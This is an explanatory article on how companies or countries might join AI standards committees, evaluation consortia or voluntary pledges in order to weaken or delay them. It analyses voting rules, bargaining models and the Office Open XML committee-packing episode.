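# Spoiler participation in AI safety standards, evaluation consortia and voluntary commitments

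## What is spoiler participation, and how do the bodies it targets decide?

Spoiler participation means joining or staying in a collective body to weaken, slow or block what that body exists to produce. In AI governance, the likely targets are standards bodies, which develop technical standards through committees; evaluation consortia, in which companies, researchers or public bodies jointly design or run tests of AI systems; and voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that companies have no legal duty to sign. These bodies usually want input from the companies whose products they will judge, because those companies know the products best.

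Halden, a hypothetical company, sells software for screening job applicants. When a committee begins writing a standard for testing such software, Halden nominates one of its engineers to join. The first draft requires developers to measure errors across age groups, publish the results and withdraw any model whose error rate exceeds a fixed limit. The engineer attends every meeting and is courteous and well prepared. She argues that the science is too unsettled for a fixed limit and that publishing results could expose trade secrets. She asks for a definition of age groups that works in every country, then finds fault with each one proposed. She also proposes changing every "shall" to "should", which in standards turns a requirement into a recommendation. Two years later, the committee's text has no limit and no duty to publish, and it only encourages developers to consider age.

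The case counts as spoiler participation only if Halden took part in order to leave the committee with a weaker, later or missing standard. It would still count if the other members had outvoted Halden's engineer and kept their limit, because the definition depends on Halden's aim. The minutes would show what the engineer did. A comparison of the first and last drafts would show dilution, meaning that the text became less demanding, and the calendar might show delay. Neither would prove that the engineer caused the change, since other members may have wanted the same cuts. Nothing in the record would show Halden's aim, and the engineer may sincerely believe that a fixed limit rewards developers who test badly.

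Real cases are harder to judge because even the participants' acts can be hard to observe. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards partly because there is little public data on how standards are developed. For many institutions, outsiders cannot find out who proposed a standard or who helped draft it.

Several more familiar kinds of behaviour resemble spoiling. A company bargaining in the ordinary way also objects and asks for softer wording, but it wants a standard in the end and will trade one clause for another to get it. It will accept a draft if the error limit is raised far enough, whereas a spoiler will find a new objection. A free-rider enjoys the result of others' work without contributing, so it has no reason to want that work to fail. Regulatory capture occurs when a whole body comes to serve the industry it oversees.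 O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who want AI safety researchers to engage more with standards, count a higher risk of capture among the drawbacks, because industry employees hold so many of the seats. A captured committee may still work fast and publish a long, strict text that suits large incumbents. Outside lobbyists can have exactly the same aim as a spoiler, but they have no draft to edit and no right to have an objection heard.

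### A term from civil wars

The term "spoiler" comes from research on peace negotiations. Stephen Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, applied it to leaders and parties who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Inside spoilers sign an agreement and then fail to carry out its main obligations. Outside spoilers stay out of the process, by choice or because others exclude them, and attack it. Stedman argued that the conduct of the international custodians of the peace decides whether spoilers succeed.

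GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of a journal article, later extended the term to groups and tactics that "actively seek to hinder, delay or undermine" a settlement, by various means and for various motives. This looser definition fits committees better, since nobody there uses violence.

When the idea of a spoiler is applied to a standards committee, outside spoilers become ordinary lobbyists or critics, and only the inside kind remains. An inside spoiler in a civil war also breaks a promise, such as a promise to disarm, and observers can check whether it was kept. A committee member has made no promise to agree. The joint Directives of two of the main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), even oblige a country that finds a late draft unacceptable to vote against it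 and give technical reasons (ISO/IEC, 2026). Because objecting is part of a member's job, the spoiler label is easy to misuse, and critics already fault Stedman's concept for letting the custodians of a process decide who counts as a spoiler. In a standards committee, the custodians are the chair and the secretariat, who judge whether an objection should hold up the work.

### ISO and IEC: experts draft, countries vote

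Halden could not vote in ISO or IEC because their members are national bodies. Each body represents a country and has an equal vote (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). A national body that wants an active part in a committee registers as a participating member (P-member) and must then vote and contribute to meetings. An observing member (O-member) receives the documents and may comment.

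A company therefore works through its country. It can help shape the national position, because at the main public vote ISO asks its members to show the draft to as many national stakeholders as possible, and each country bases its vote on their comments. The company's employees can also serve in the working groups that write the drafts. P-members appoint these experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the country. Halden's engineer would sit in such a group.

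After an optional preliminary stage, a project goes through the steps below and ends in publication.

| Stage | Document | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members | Two-thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least four or five P-members, depending on the committee's size |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in the working group | Consensus in the group |
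| Committee | Committee draft | The chair, after comments from national bodies | Consensus among P-members |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies | The same two thresholds |

The approval vote falls away when the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

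Until the enquiry, progress depends on consensus. ISO/IEC define it as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for members of the European standards body CEN, defines unanimity as the "absence of negative votes".

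The committee's leadership has to judge how almost every term in the definition applies. Opposition counts as sustained only if it comes up at minuted meetings and is maintained by an important part of the interests concerned, and the leadership decides case by case which interests those are. The leaders record an objection that falls short and carry on. They must try in good faith to resolve one that qualifies, but they need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. Where doubt remains about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can be enough to send it forward, though the opponents may appeal. Halden's engineer therefore could not stop a determined chair on her own. She would have to persuade other members, wear them down, or happen to have a chair who treats consensus as unanimity.

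From the enquiry stage onwards, a vote count decides whether a text passes. Suppose that thirty P-members vote and no other country does. The two-thirds rule alone would allow ten votes against, but the cap of one quarter allows only seven, so eight countries can stop the text. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted, so a country with purely commercial objections has to find technical ones for its vote to count.

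A long enough delay can also block a project. Committees must respond to every comment they receive, and ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. The deadline keeps projects from continuing indefinitely.

### CEN and CENELEC: larger countries weigh more

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, work similarly. National members send delegations to committees and appoint experts to working groups. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair must first seek unanimity and then consensus. If neither is reached, the committee can decide by majority and record the remaining opposition. The draft then goes to a 12-week public enquiry, which includes a vote, and then to an eight-week formal vote. The committee may skip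 the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive and no technical changes follow.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, weight their members' votes. A standard passes in CEN with 55 per cent of the votes cast, provided that the countries in favour hold 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. A few populous countries can therefore block a text that most members support, and a company with influence in those countries has more leverage than it would in ISO.

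Under their *Voting policy*, CEN and CENELEC count votes twice on standards that the European Commission has asked for, once for all members and once for only the "Blue-type" members, the national bodies of the European Economic Area. If the Blue-type members approve, the standard passes even if the full membership rejects it. If they refuse while the full membership approves, the technical board looks for a compromise, and if it finds none, the Blue-type members decide. CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480* (2023) dates the change to 10 July 2023. It also covers joint committees of the two organisations, such as JTC 21, which writes the standards for the EU's AI Act.

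### Bodies in which people or companies take part directly

Other standards bodies don't require participants to represent a country. In the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, individuals vote in some projects and entities such as companies vote in others. Either way, a draft needs a supermajority of the balloting group. Fort doubts that the IEEE is truly international because its participants come disproportionately from the United States.

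The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols, has no formal membership and takes no formal votes on its standards. Individuals argue in meetings and on mailing lists, and the chairs of each working group judge whether there is "rough consensus", which is possible even if some participants still object. A spoiler therefore gains less from bringing in more people than it would in a ballot, and more from raising objections that sound plausible, because the chairs have to make sure the group has dealt with them.

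Evaluation consortia have no common set of rules. Roberts and Ziosi mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, alongside the AI safety and security institutes that governments have set up. All of them produce guidance, benchmarks or technical reports that often function much like formal standards. Who controls this work depends partly on the group's charter, which can set who may join and who approves a test, and partly on funding, which members can withdraw. Access to the models also matters, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers decides how deeply outsiders may examine it, whatever the group's voting rules.

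Organisers of a voluntary commitment circulate a text, and each company signs or declines, without a vote. A reluctant company has its best opportunity to weaken the text before the signing, when organisers who want a long list of names may soften the wording to gain one more. After signing, it can choose to do little of what it pledged. Because there is no formal enquiry and no duty to record objections, a pledge may leave even less of a written record than a standard.

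### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A company can ignore a standard it dislikes if the standard is voluntary in practice, and many do. Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi described low take-up of international AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. But Cihon (2019) had already pointed out in *Standards for AI Governance* that existing institutions can enforce nominally voluntary standards through law and market pressure. In 2019, the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from standards work.

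One legal route is direct reference, in which lawmakers make a private body's existing standard part of the law by citing it. O'Keefe and colleagues write that this happens often in the United States.

In the European Union, a law states its requirements in general terms. The Commission then issues a standardisation request, a legal act that asks the European standards bodies to draft a standard by a set deadline. The standard they produce is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, anything that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Roberts and Ziosi note that CEN and CENELEC standards will have this effect under the AI Act. A company may comply in another way, but it must then itself show that it meets the requirements.

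The presumption makes a weak standard valuable to a company. Suppose that a law requires "appropriate" testing of hiring software. If the harmonised standard sets a maximum error rate, Halden must meet it or show by some other means that its testing is good enough. If the standard only requires developers to consider error rates, and the Commission accepts and cites it, Halden gets the same presumption by recording that it considered them. Removing one sentence from the standard in a working group can therefore help the company as much as amending the law.

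A European standard also displaces national ones. CEN-CENELEC's rules require members to adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any that conflict, and bar them from publishing one that adds requirements within its scope. This restriction on publishing, called "standstill", normally begins when the European project does. A member that wants to issue its own new standard in the meantime needs the technical board's permission, so a stalled European project can also hold up stricter national work.

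Weaknesses can also carry over from international standards. CEN and CENELEC must first consider whether published international work would be acceptable as a European standard, and many of the standards for the AI Act derive from ISO and IEC texts. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, although Roberts and Ziosi point to broad exceptions where such a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate.

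## Why would an organisation join a body whose work it wants to fail?

A company that dislikes a coming standard can ignore the committee, which costs nothing. Taking part costs money, so a spoiler needs some reason to think that a seat will earn back more than it costs. In simplified form, joining pays when

expected savings from delay + expected savings from a weaker text + reputational gain > cost of taking part.

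Halden, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, expects the new testing standard to cost it €2 million for every month it is in force. Taking part in the committee will cost €1 million in salaries, travel and fees. If its engineer delays the standard by three months, Halden saves €6 million and comes out €5 million ahead. Even a one-in-six chance of that delay is worth €1 million, enough to cover the cost of taking part. If Halden also sees a one-in-ten chance of removing a duty that would otherwise cost it €4 million, that chance is worth €0.4 million, and Halden then needs only a one-in-ten chance of the delay to break even.

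These savings are easy to overstate. Only the delay that the engineer causes counts, so if the committee was going to finish three months late anyway, Halden has wasted its €1 million. The monthly cost must also be one that Halden avoids permanently, such as extra testing or lost sales. If the standard instead imposes a single cost of €24 million, a three-month delay only postpones it, which at 8 per cent annual interest saves about €480,000, less than half the cost of taking part.

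Real memberships can cost much less than Halden's. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an estimate that a medium-sized or large company that uses a technology spends about $50,000 a year on each standards body it belongs to. Halden would earn that back with less than a day's delay. Companies that contribute technology may spend considerably more, but one more membership is routine for the largest of them. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 bodies in 2003.

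Companies also have commercial reasons for resisting a standard, and these have little to do with its technical merits. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) says that a company may try to block or delay a standard if a rival is further ahead with products that use it. A company with many customers may resist a standard that makes it easier for them to leave. Ember, a networking start-up, allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology. Even if the allegation is true, Ember may have wanted the rest of each standard to succeed.

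In AI the savings could be large, because a late standard can delay the law that depends on it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the slow progress of European standards was a key factor in postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Standards run late for many ordinary reasons, but the postponement gave every company facing those duties more time.

The reputational gain is harder to measure. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes how companies can signal support for governance by announcing watermarks that identify AI-made content, often without disclosing technical details or letting anyone verify them. A committee seat could offer a similar benefit. Halden can tell customers that it helps to write the testing standard, and they can't easily find out what its engineer argued for. For this reason, voluntary programmes may attract companies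 with poor records, a problem known as adverse selection.

### The law of the least ambitious program

How far one member can weaken a text depends on the decision rule. Arild Underdal, a political scientist who studied fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic, argued in 1980 that when all significant parties must agree, and they judge a measure only on its own merits, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace this law to three assumptions: decisions need everyone's consent, states act rationally on the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own payoff.

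A hypothetical committee is choosing how strict a standard should be, on a scale where 0 is the status quo. Its five members' ideal levels are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Each member accepts any text at least as close to its ideal as 0 is, so the strictest text it accepts is twice its ideal. The members' limits are therefore 4, 10, 12, 14 and 18. If everyone must agree, the text can't be stricter than 4, although four of the five would accept 10.

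Now a sixth member joins, with an ideal of 0.5. It accepts nothing above 1, so if all six must agree, the standard can't exceed 1. (A member with an ideal of 0 would accept no standard at all.) Under a two-thirds rule, the newcomer changes nothing, because the committee still needs four votes and four members still accept 10.

ISO's rule gives a result in between, because it also requires that no more than a quarter of the votes go against a text. One vote against out of five is within that limit, but two out of six exceeds it. To pass anything, the committee now has to win over the member that wants 2, so the cap falls to 4.

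| Decision rule | Strictest possible text, five members | After the sixth member joins |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 4 | 1 |
| Two-thirds in favour | 10 | 10 |
| Two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against | 10 | 4 |

If the others persuade the member that wants 2 to abstain, the cap goes back to 10 under ISO's rule, which does not count abstentions.

The caps only show which texts could pass. As Hovi and Sprinz point out, the order of voting can decide which one does. Suppose the original five members need unanimity and have two drafts, with strictness 2 and 3. All five prefer either draft to nothing. If they vote on 3 first, the least enthusiastic member can reject it, knowing that the others will then accept 2. If they vote on 2 first, the others can reject it, knowing that this member will then accept 3. A chair who sets the order therefore has some power over a reluctant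 member, even one with a veto.

Underdal later added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement can't do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. A small company is unlikely to be pivotal to a pledge by AI developers, but the largest developer may be.

A reluctant member can have more power than the formal rules give it when a body that could vote decides by consensus instead. In data on international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, unanimity and consensus made up 47 per cent of the decision rules on paper but 79 per cent of those in actual use.

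Timing also matters, because a unanimity rule protects whatever is already in place. In 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the effects of European Court of Justice rulings, but failed because changing the treaty required unanimity. Under such a rule, a spoiler has much more to gain from joining before a body adopts its first strict text than afterwards, when the text's supporters can veto changes to it.

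### The war of attrition

A member without a formal veto can still delay a committee. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for companies to settle on a common technology. In a committee, each side holds out for its own proposal until one gives in, which economists call a war of attrition. In a market, companies commit without negotiating and hope others will follow. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower but more likely to reach agreement, and that it does better overall, even allowing for the value of speed.

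Farrell and Simcoe built on this in a model published in its final form in 2012. Two companies each propose a design, and each knows the quality of only its own. They can't pay each other or compromise, so each decides how long to hold out. Both benefit from whichever design wins, but the winner gets a larger share. Vested interest, v, is the difference between the two shares divided by the loser's share. If the winner gets 50 per cent more than the loser, v is 0.5.

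At every moment, a company compares the cost of waiting a little longer with the chance that its rival is about to give in, multiplied by the gain from winning. The company with the better design gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and its design prevails. The cost of this selection is delay, which grows with v. For one simple distribution of quality that fits the model, a company gives in after

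t = (v / r) × ln q

years, where r is the annual discount rate, q is the quality of its design as a multiple of the worst possible one, and ln is the natural logarithm. With v at 0.5, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a design twice as good as the worst, the company holds out for about three and a half years. If the winner gets double the loser's share, v is 1 and the wait is about seven years. Simcoe's measurements at the IETF, the internet standards body, also link signs of vested interest to slower decisions.

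A spoiler doesn't fit this model, which assumes that both companies would rather have either design than no standard, so that waiting hurts them both. Halden gains €2 million from each month without a standard, minus about €40,000 for its engineer if the €1 million covers two years, so it has reason to hold out even if its opponents will never give in. Its opponents might lose €1 million a month by waiting and gain €10 million if Halden gave in. They should hold out for another month only if they see at least a one in ten chance that Halden will give in during that month.

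The side that gains from the status quo can therefore hold out longer than the side that needs a standard. Opponents who mistake Halden for an ordinary bargainer will wait for a concession it never makes. Their best option is to settle for a weak text at once, if Halden will accept one, or to find a way to bypass Halden.

When a spoiler is present, patience also stops being evidence of quality, since the companies willing to wait longest may just be those that profit from having no standard. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that things other than quality affect how long companies will wait. Small companies are often keener to have a standard than large ones, so the process may favour large companies' proposals. The cost of taking part can also skew the membership towards companies with strong vested interests, because those with little at stake leave the work to others.

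Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral participant end the wait by choosing one of the two designs at random. In the example above, the neutral participant should choose immediately if v is greater than 1 and let the contest run if v is smaller. A random choice would hurt Halden because it produces a standard. ISO's deadline for unfinished projects could help Halden because it cancels the project, although supporters could propose it again.

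### Broad membership or deep commitments

If one reluctant member can do this much damage, organisers may prefer a smaller group. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argued that large international bodies tend to achieve deeper cooperation if they start with few members rather than many. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains the reasoning with an example of eleven countries, ranked from most to least cooperative. Those that join vote by simple majority on one pollution limit for all members. If all eleven join, the limit is the one the sixth country wants, because that country is in the middle. If only the first five join, the third country is in the middle and the limit is stricter. The founders can admit the other countries later, once those countries also want a strict limit.

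The same thing happens in the six-member committee. Without the members that want 0.5 and 2, the cap under unanimity rises from 1 to 10, though only four members would then have agreed to the text.

World trade offers some evidence of such a trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce and Eldredge) found that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, became less effective at promoting trade between their members as membership grew. Trade figures can't show whether later members held back new agreements, let alone whether they did so deliberately. For climate policy, *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) concluded that overcoming Underdal's law requires smaller agreements among the countries that matter most.

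Organisers may not be free to choose how many members a body has or how much those members contribute. In a model by Stone and colleagues, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leading state forms a broader one whose members contribute little.

Gilligan argues that the trade-off is not general, because it depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can commit to different levels, a reluctant country can promise a little without lowering what the others promise, so keeping it out only reduces the number of countries that cooperate. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different emission levels for different countries.

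A technical standard usually sets the same requirements for everyone, so the trade-off affects it more than it affects many treaties. Committees can reduce the trade-off by including optional parts or several levels of performance. In a voluntary commitment, each company can promise something different, so a reluctant signatory need not weaken the others' promises unless the organisers insist on a common text. Evaluation consortia have a different problem, because the company they would most like to exclude may own the models they most need to test.

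### What can make spoiling unprofitable?

The members who want a standard could pay Halden to stop. Halden gains €6 million from a three-month delay, so a larger payment should be enough, if the others gain even more from finishing on time. Standards bodies do not encourage such deals. Farrell and Simcoe explain that payments between competitors could raise antitrust problems and that companies might submit weak proposals just to be bought off. Members could instead trade support across projects, but the one that receives help first may not return it.

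Compensating the spoiler's allies can work better. In the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious party in negotiations over a European directive on large combustion plants, which required unanimity. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments isolated the UK by compensating its former coalition partners, and it eventually made concessions. The tactic depends on the last opponent disliking isolation, because a government that didn't mind standing alone could have kept using its veto.

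Reputation deters spoiling only if outsiders or other members are likely to notice it. If Halden expects a net gain of €5 million and sees one chance in ten of exposure, exposure would have to cost it more than €50 million to deter it. The chance may be even smaller, since outsiders often can't find out who proposed or drafted a standard. Other members see more, so a company that needs their goodwill on the next project has a stronger reason not to spoil this one.

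The threat of a law works by changing what happens if the committee fails. Suppose failure by the six-member committee would lead to a law with strictness 6 instead of keeping strictness at 0. The member that wants 0.5 would now prefer almost any milder text to failure, so it no longer gains by blocking. But the member that wants 6 would get it from the law, so it can veto everything else. The unanimity rule, which used to cap the text at 1, now leads to a strictness of 6. The threat has to be believable. The European Commission can make such a threat because it can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

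Even without a stricter fallback, a law that takes effect on a fixed date can make delay harmful to providers. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that, besides giving a presumption of conformity, harmonised standards let providers of some high-risk systems check their own compliance instead of going to a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses products. If the law applied on time and the standards did not exist, providers would have the duties without the easier way of meeting them. Delay benefits them only if lawmakers respond to a late standard by postponing the law, as they did with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

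Companies can also be wrong about how a standard would affect them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that share profits, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, some minimum safety levels make the technology safer and leave both companies better off, because without a rule neither can rely on the other to invest enough. A company in that position would hurt itself by blocking the rule.

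The same model implies that a spoiler can do more harm by watering down a rule than by blocking it. If the minimum safety standard applies to the company that adapts the system and is too low, the company that builds the system may invest less in safety, and the product can end up less safe than it would have been with no rule.

### When does staying outside pay better?

Joining is worthwhile only if it beats staying out, and often it doesn't. A three-month delay helps every company that faces the standard, including those that did nothing to cause it. If a competitor's engineer is already slowing the committee down, Halden can keep its €1 million and get the same delay. Spoilers therefore face a free-rider problem, and the company most likely to pay for obstruction is one large enough to profit even if it bears the whole cost.

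The voting rule may also leave a newcomer with little influence. Under the two-thirds rule in the example, the sixth member did not change the cap, so it did not need to join unless it expected to weaken the draft before the vote.

Membership can bring duties too. Many standards bodies require members to disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable terms. But these bodies can't protect users of a standard from the patents of companies that never joined, as Farrell and Simcoe note in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. A company with a valuable patent may therefore earn more by staying out.

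An organisation can instead go to another standards body. *Four Paths to Compatibility* describes a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a technology's owner picks the friendliest standards body whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the technology. Halden could take a weaker test to another committee and show customers that committee's certificate, as long as they trusted it.

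Refusing to join is easiest when an agreement binds only those who sign it. Gilligan points out that a state on the losing side of a treaty negotiation can stay out, and that members can't always stop outsiders from benefiting. A company that declines a voluntary safety commitment likewise keeps its freedom, and still gains if the signatories' caution makes the public trust AI more. Halden gains less freedom by staying out of the work on a European harmonised standard, because the AI Act applies to its software whether or not it takes part.

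## What happens when new members join only to vote?

Committee packing means bringing in new members or voters to decide a particular vote. A dozen newcomers can decide the result, though a single newcomer with one vote may change nothing, as in the six-member committee with its two-thirds rule. Packing is easier to detect than most tactics because anyone with the membership lists and voting records can check when each member joined and how it voted, but it is much harder to find out who asked a member to join.

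The best-known case in ISO and IEC is the approval of Office Open XML, a set of Microsoft file formats, in 2007 and 2008. New members joined to help pass the standard, so this was not spoiler participation. But the influx also stalled unrelated work in one subcommittee, apparently by accident.

### A 6,000-page text on the fast track

Office Open XML covers word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006. IBM backed OpenDocument, and Microsoft complained that IBM and others were lobbying governments to require it. An ISO standard of its own would help Microsoft keep those governments as customers.

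Microsoft took its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard of about 6,000 pages in December 2006. Ecma then submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, under the fast-track procedure. This procedure skips the working and committee drafts, so national bodies first see the text as a finished proposal. According to an ISO statement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), they had one month to review it and five months to vote. The fast track makes it easier to pack a committee, since a newcomer can influence the outcome without attending years of drafting meetings.

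Under ISO's usual rules, the text needed two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. An observing member's vote counted only towards the second requirement, but a country could make its vote count towards both by upgrading to P-member.

Eleven countries became P-members of JTC 1 in the six months after the fast track began, raising the total from 30 to 41. Computerworld's *Critics* listed them as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela.

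When voting closed on 2 September 2007, 51 countries had approved the text, 18 had rejected it and 18 had abstained. The text failed both tests. Of the 32 P-members that voted for or against it, 17 (53 per cent) were in favour, but it needed 22. Of all 69 votes for or against, 18 (26 per cent) were negative, one more than allowed. The new P-members voted very differently from the rest.

| P-members of JTC 1 | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour, without abstentions |
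|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 newcomers | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| The other 30 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| All 41 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 53% |

The upgrades therefore raised the text's result on the first test by 17 percentage points, but it still fell well short of passing. They made no difference to the second test, because the same countries could have voted as observers.

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the same ballot as a success because 51 members, or 74 per cent of the qualified votes, had backed the format. That figure gives every country equal weight and leaves out the separate test for P-members.

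Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who followed the ballot closely, concluded that the new P-members had upgraded solely to vote yes. In *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* (2007), he noted that most had upgraded at the last minute, before opponents could try to persuade them. His evidence that Microsoft was behind the upgrades was circumstantial, and his firm represented OASIS, the consortium that developed OpenDocument. Ecuador's vote against the text also shows that not every newcomer sided with Microsoft. But chance is unlikely to explain why nine of the eleven members that upgraded late voted yes when most of the older members that took a side voted no.

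### The Swedish memo

The evidence of recruitment is more direct inside some countries, where national committees decide how to vote. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee sent a memo to two of the company's business partners, asking them to join the committee at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) and vote for Office Open XML in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft told SIS about the memo. Jason Matusow, a director in Microsoft's standards strategy team, said that the employee had acted alone and against company policy, and that the company had retracted the offer as soon as it found out.

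About 80 per cent of the Swedish committee's votes were in favour. SIS annulled the result because one company had cast more than one vote, which SIS's rules prohibited, and not because of the memo. The rules allowed members to join shortly before a vote, so SIS later changed its procedure to require them to take part in the work before they can vote.

The memo proves that one employee offered an inducement to two companies. It does not prove that Microsoft's management wanted this, or that other newcomers received similar offers. Updegrove wrote in the comments to *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007) that the people who had increased attendance at the Swedish meeting were documented as Microsoft partners. Microsoft did not deny encouraging partners to join standards bodies. According to a news report that one of Updegrove's readers quoted, Tom Robertson of Microsoft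 said that the "old guard" in these bodies needed rejuvenation and compared the recruitment to a voter registration drive.

Opponents of the format could join too. Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to 30, and all the original members wanted to vote no. A majority of the enlarged committee agreed with them, so some newcomers must have been opponents. Norway voted no in 2007. In 2008, the national standards body's administration overrode the committee's majority and changed the vote to yes, which shows that packing a committee gains little if someone else makes the final decision.

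### Approval and appeals

A proposal that fails a fast-track ballot can get a second chance. Countries had sent about 3,500 comments with their votes, and ISO (2008) reported that removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues. Delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to settle them. They discussed the issues countries had marked as priorities, then voted without discussion on the rest, which covered about 80 per cent of Ecma's proposed changes.

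National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did so for the text to pass. This time 75 per cent of P-members' votes were in favour and 14 per cent of all votes were against. The Czech Republic and Norway, both P-members before the surge, were among those that switched from no to yes. Changed votes therefore explain the difference between the two results better than new memberships do. It is unclear from the percentages alone whether the text would still have passed without the eleven newcomers.

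Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over the conduct of the Geneva meeting. Venezuela was one of the eleven newcomers and had voted yes in 2007, which is further evidence that the newcomers did not act as a disciplined bloc. The management boards of ISO and IEC both dropped the appeals rather than set up a conciliation panel, as Updegrove reported in *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008). ISO's secretary-general said that the project had followed JTC 1's rules, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008. Germany's standards body also found no serious breach, but it concluded that the fast-track rules needed to change.

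### How the new members stalled SC 34

The side effect appeared in SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats. SC 34 organised the Geneva meeting, but its members had no separate vote on approving Office Open XML. It had its own list of P-members, which eleven countries joined or moved up to in August and early September 2007. Only four of them (Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan and Venezuela) were among the eleven that had upgraded in JTC 1. The other seven were Chile, Egypt, New Zealand, Poland, Romania, South Africa and Sri Lanka. Ken Holman, who managed the subcommittee's secretariat, welcomed the eleven new SC 34 P-members in weekly memos that Updegrove reprinted in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*.

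Under JTC 1's rules at the time, a ballot failed if more than half of the P-members did not respond, though an abstention counted as a response. SC 34 would have needed 14 responses to each ballot with 27 P-members, but it needed 19 with 38, so newcomers that did not respond made it harder for the others to reach a decision.

The first three ballots to close after the Office Open XML vote all failed this test. One was on a correction to RELAX NG, a language for describing the structure of XML documents. The subcommittee's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 872* (2007) records eight approvals, six abstentions and no votes against. The correction failed because only 14 of the 38 members, or 36.8 per cent, responded.

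Without the eleven new members, this ballot would still have failed by a single response, because only 13 of the other 27 members (48.1 per cent) responded. Updegrove wrote that it would have passed. He would have been right if all 14 responses had come from those 27 members (51.9 per cent), but one came from Poland, which was among the eleven.

The same calculation for two other ballots shows how much the newcomers' effect varied. Both asked whether SC 34 should set up a formal liaison with a group called the XML Guild. The *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) covers the earlier ballot, which closed in September, when the list had only 32 P-members, including six of the eleven. The *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 907* (2007) covers the later one.

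| Ballot | Closing date in 2007 | Responses | Responses without the newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML Guild, earlier ballot | 3 September | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| RELAX NG correction | 4 October | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 13 of 27 (48.1%) |
| XML Guild, later ballot | 10 November | 19 of 38 (50.0%) | 16 of 27 (59.3%) |

The September ballot would have failed with or without the newcomers. The November ballot passed with 19 responses, the minimum it needed, and one of those was an abstention from Malta. Another SC 34 ballot, on a language for renaming parts of a document, also drew 19 responses.

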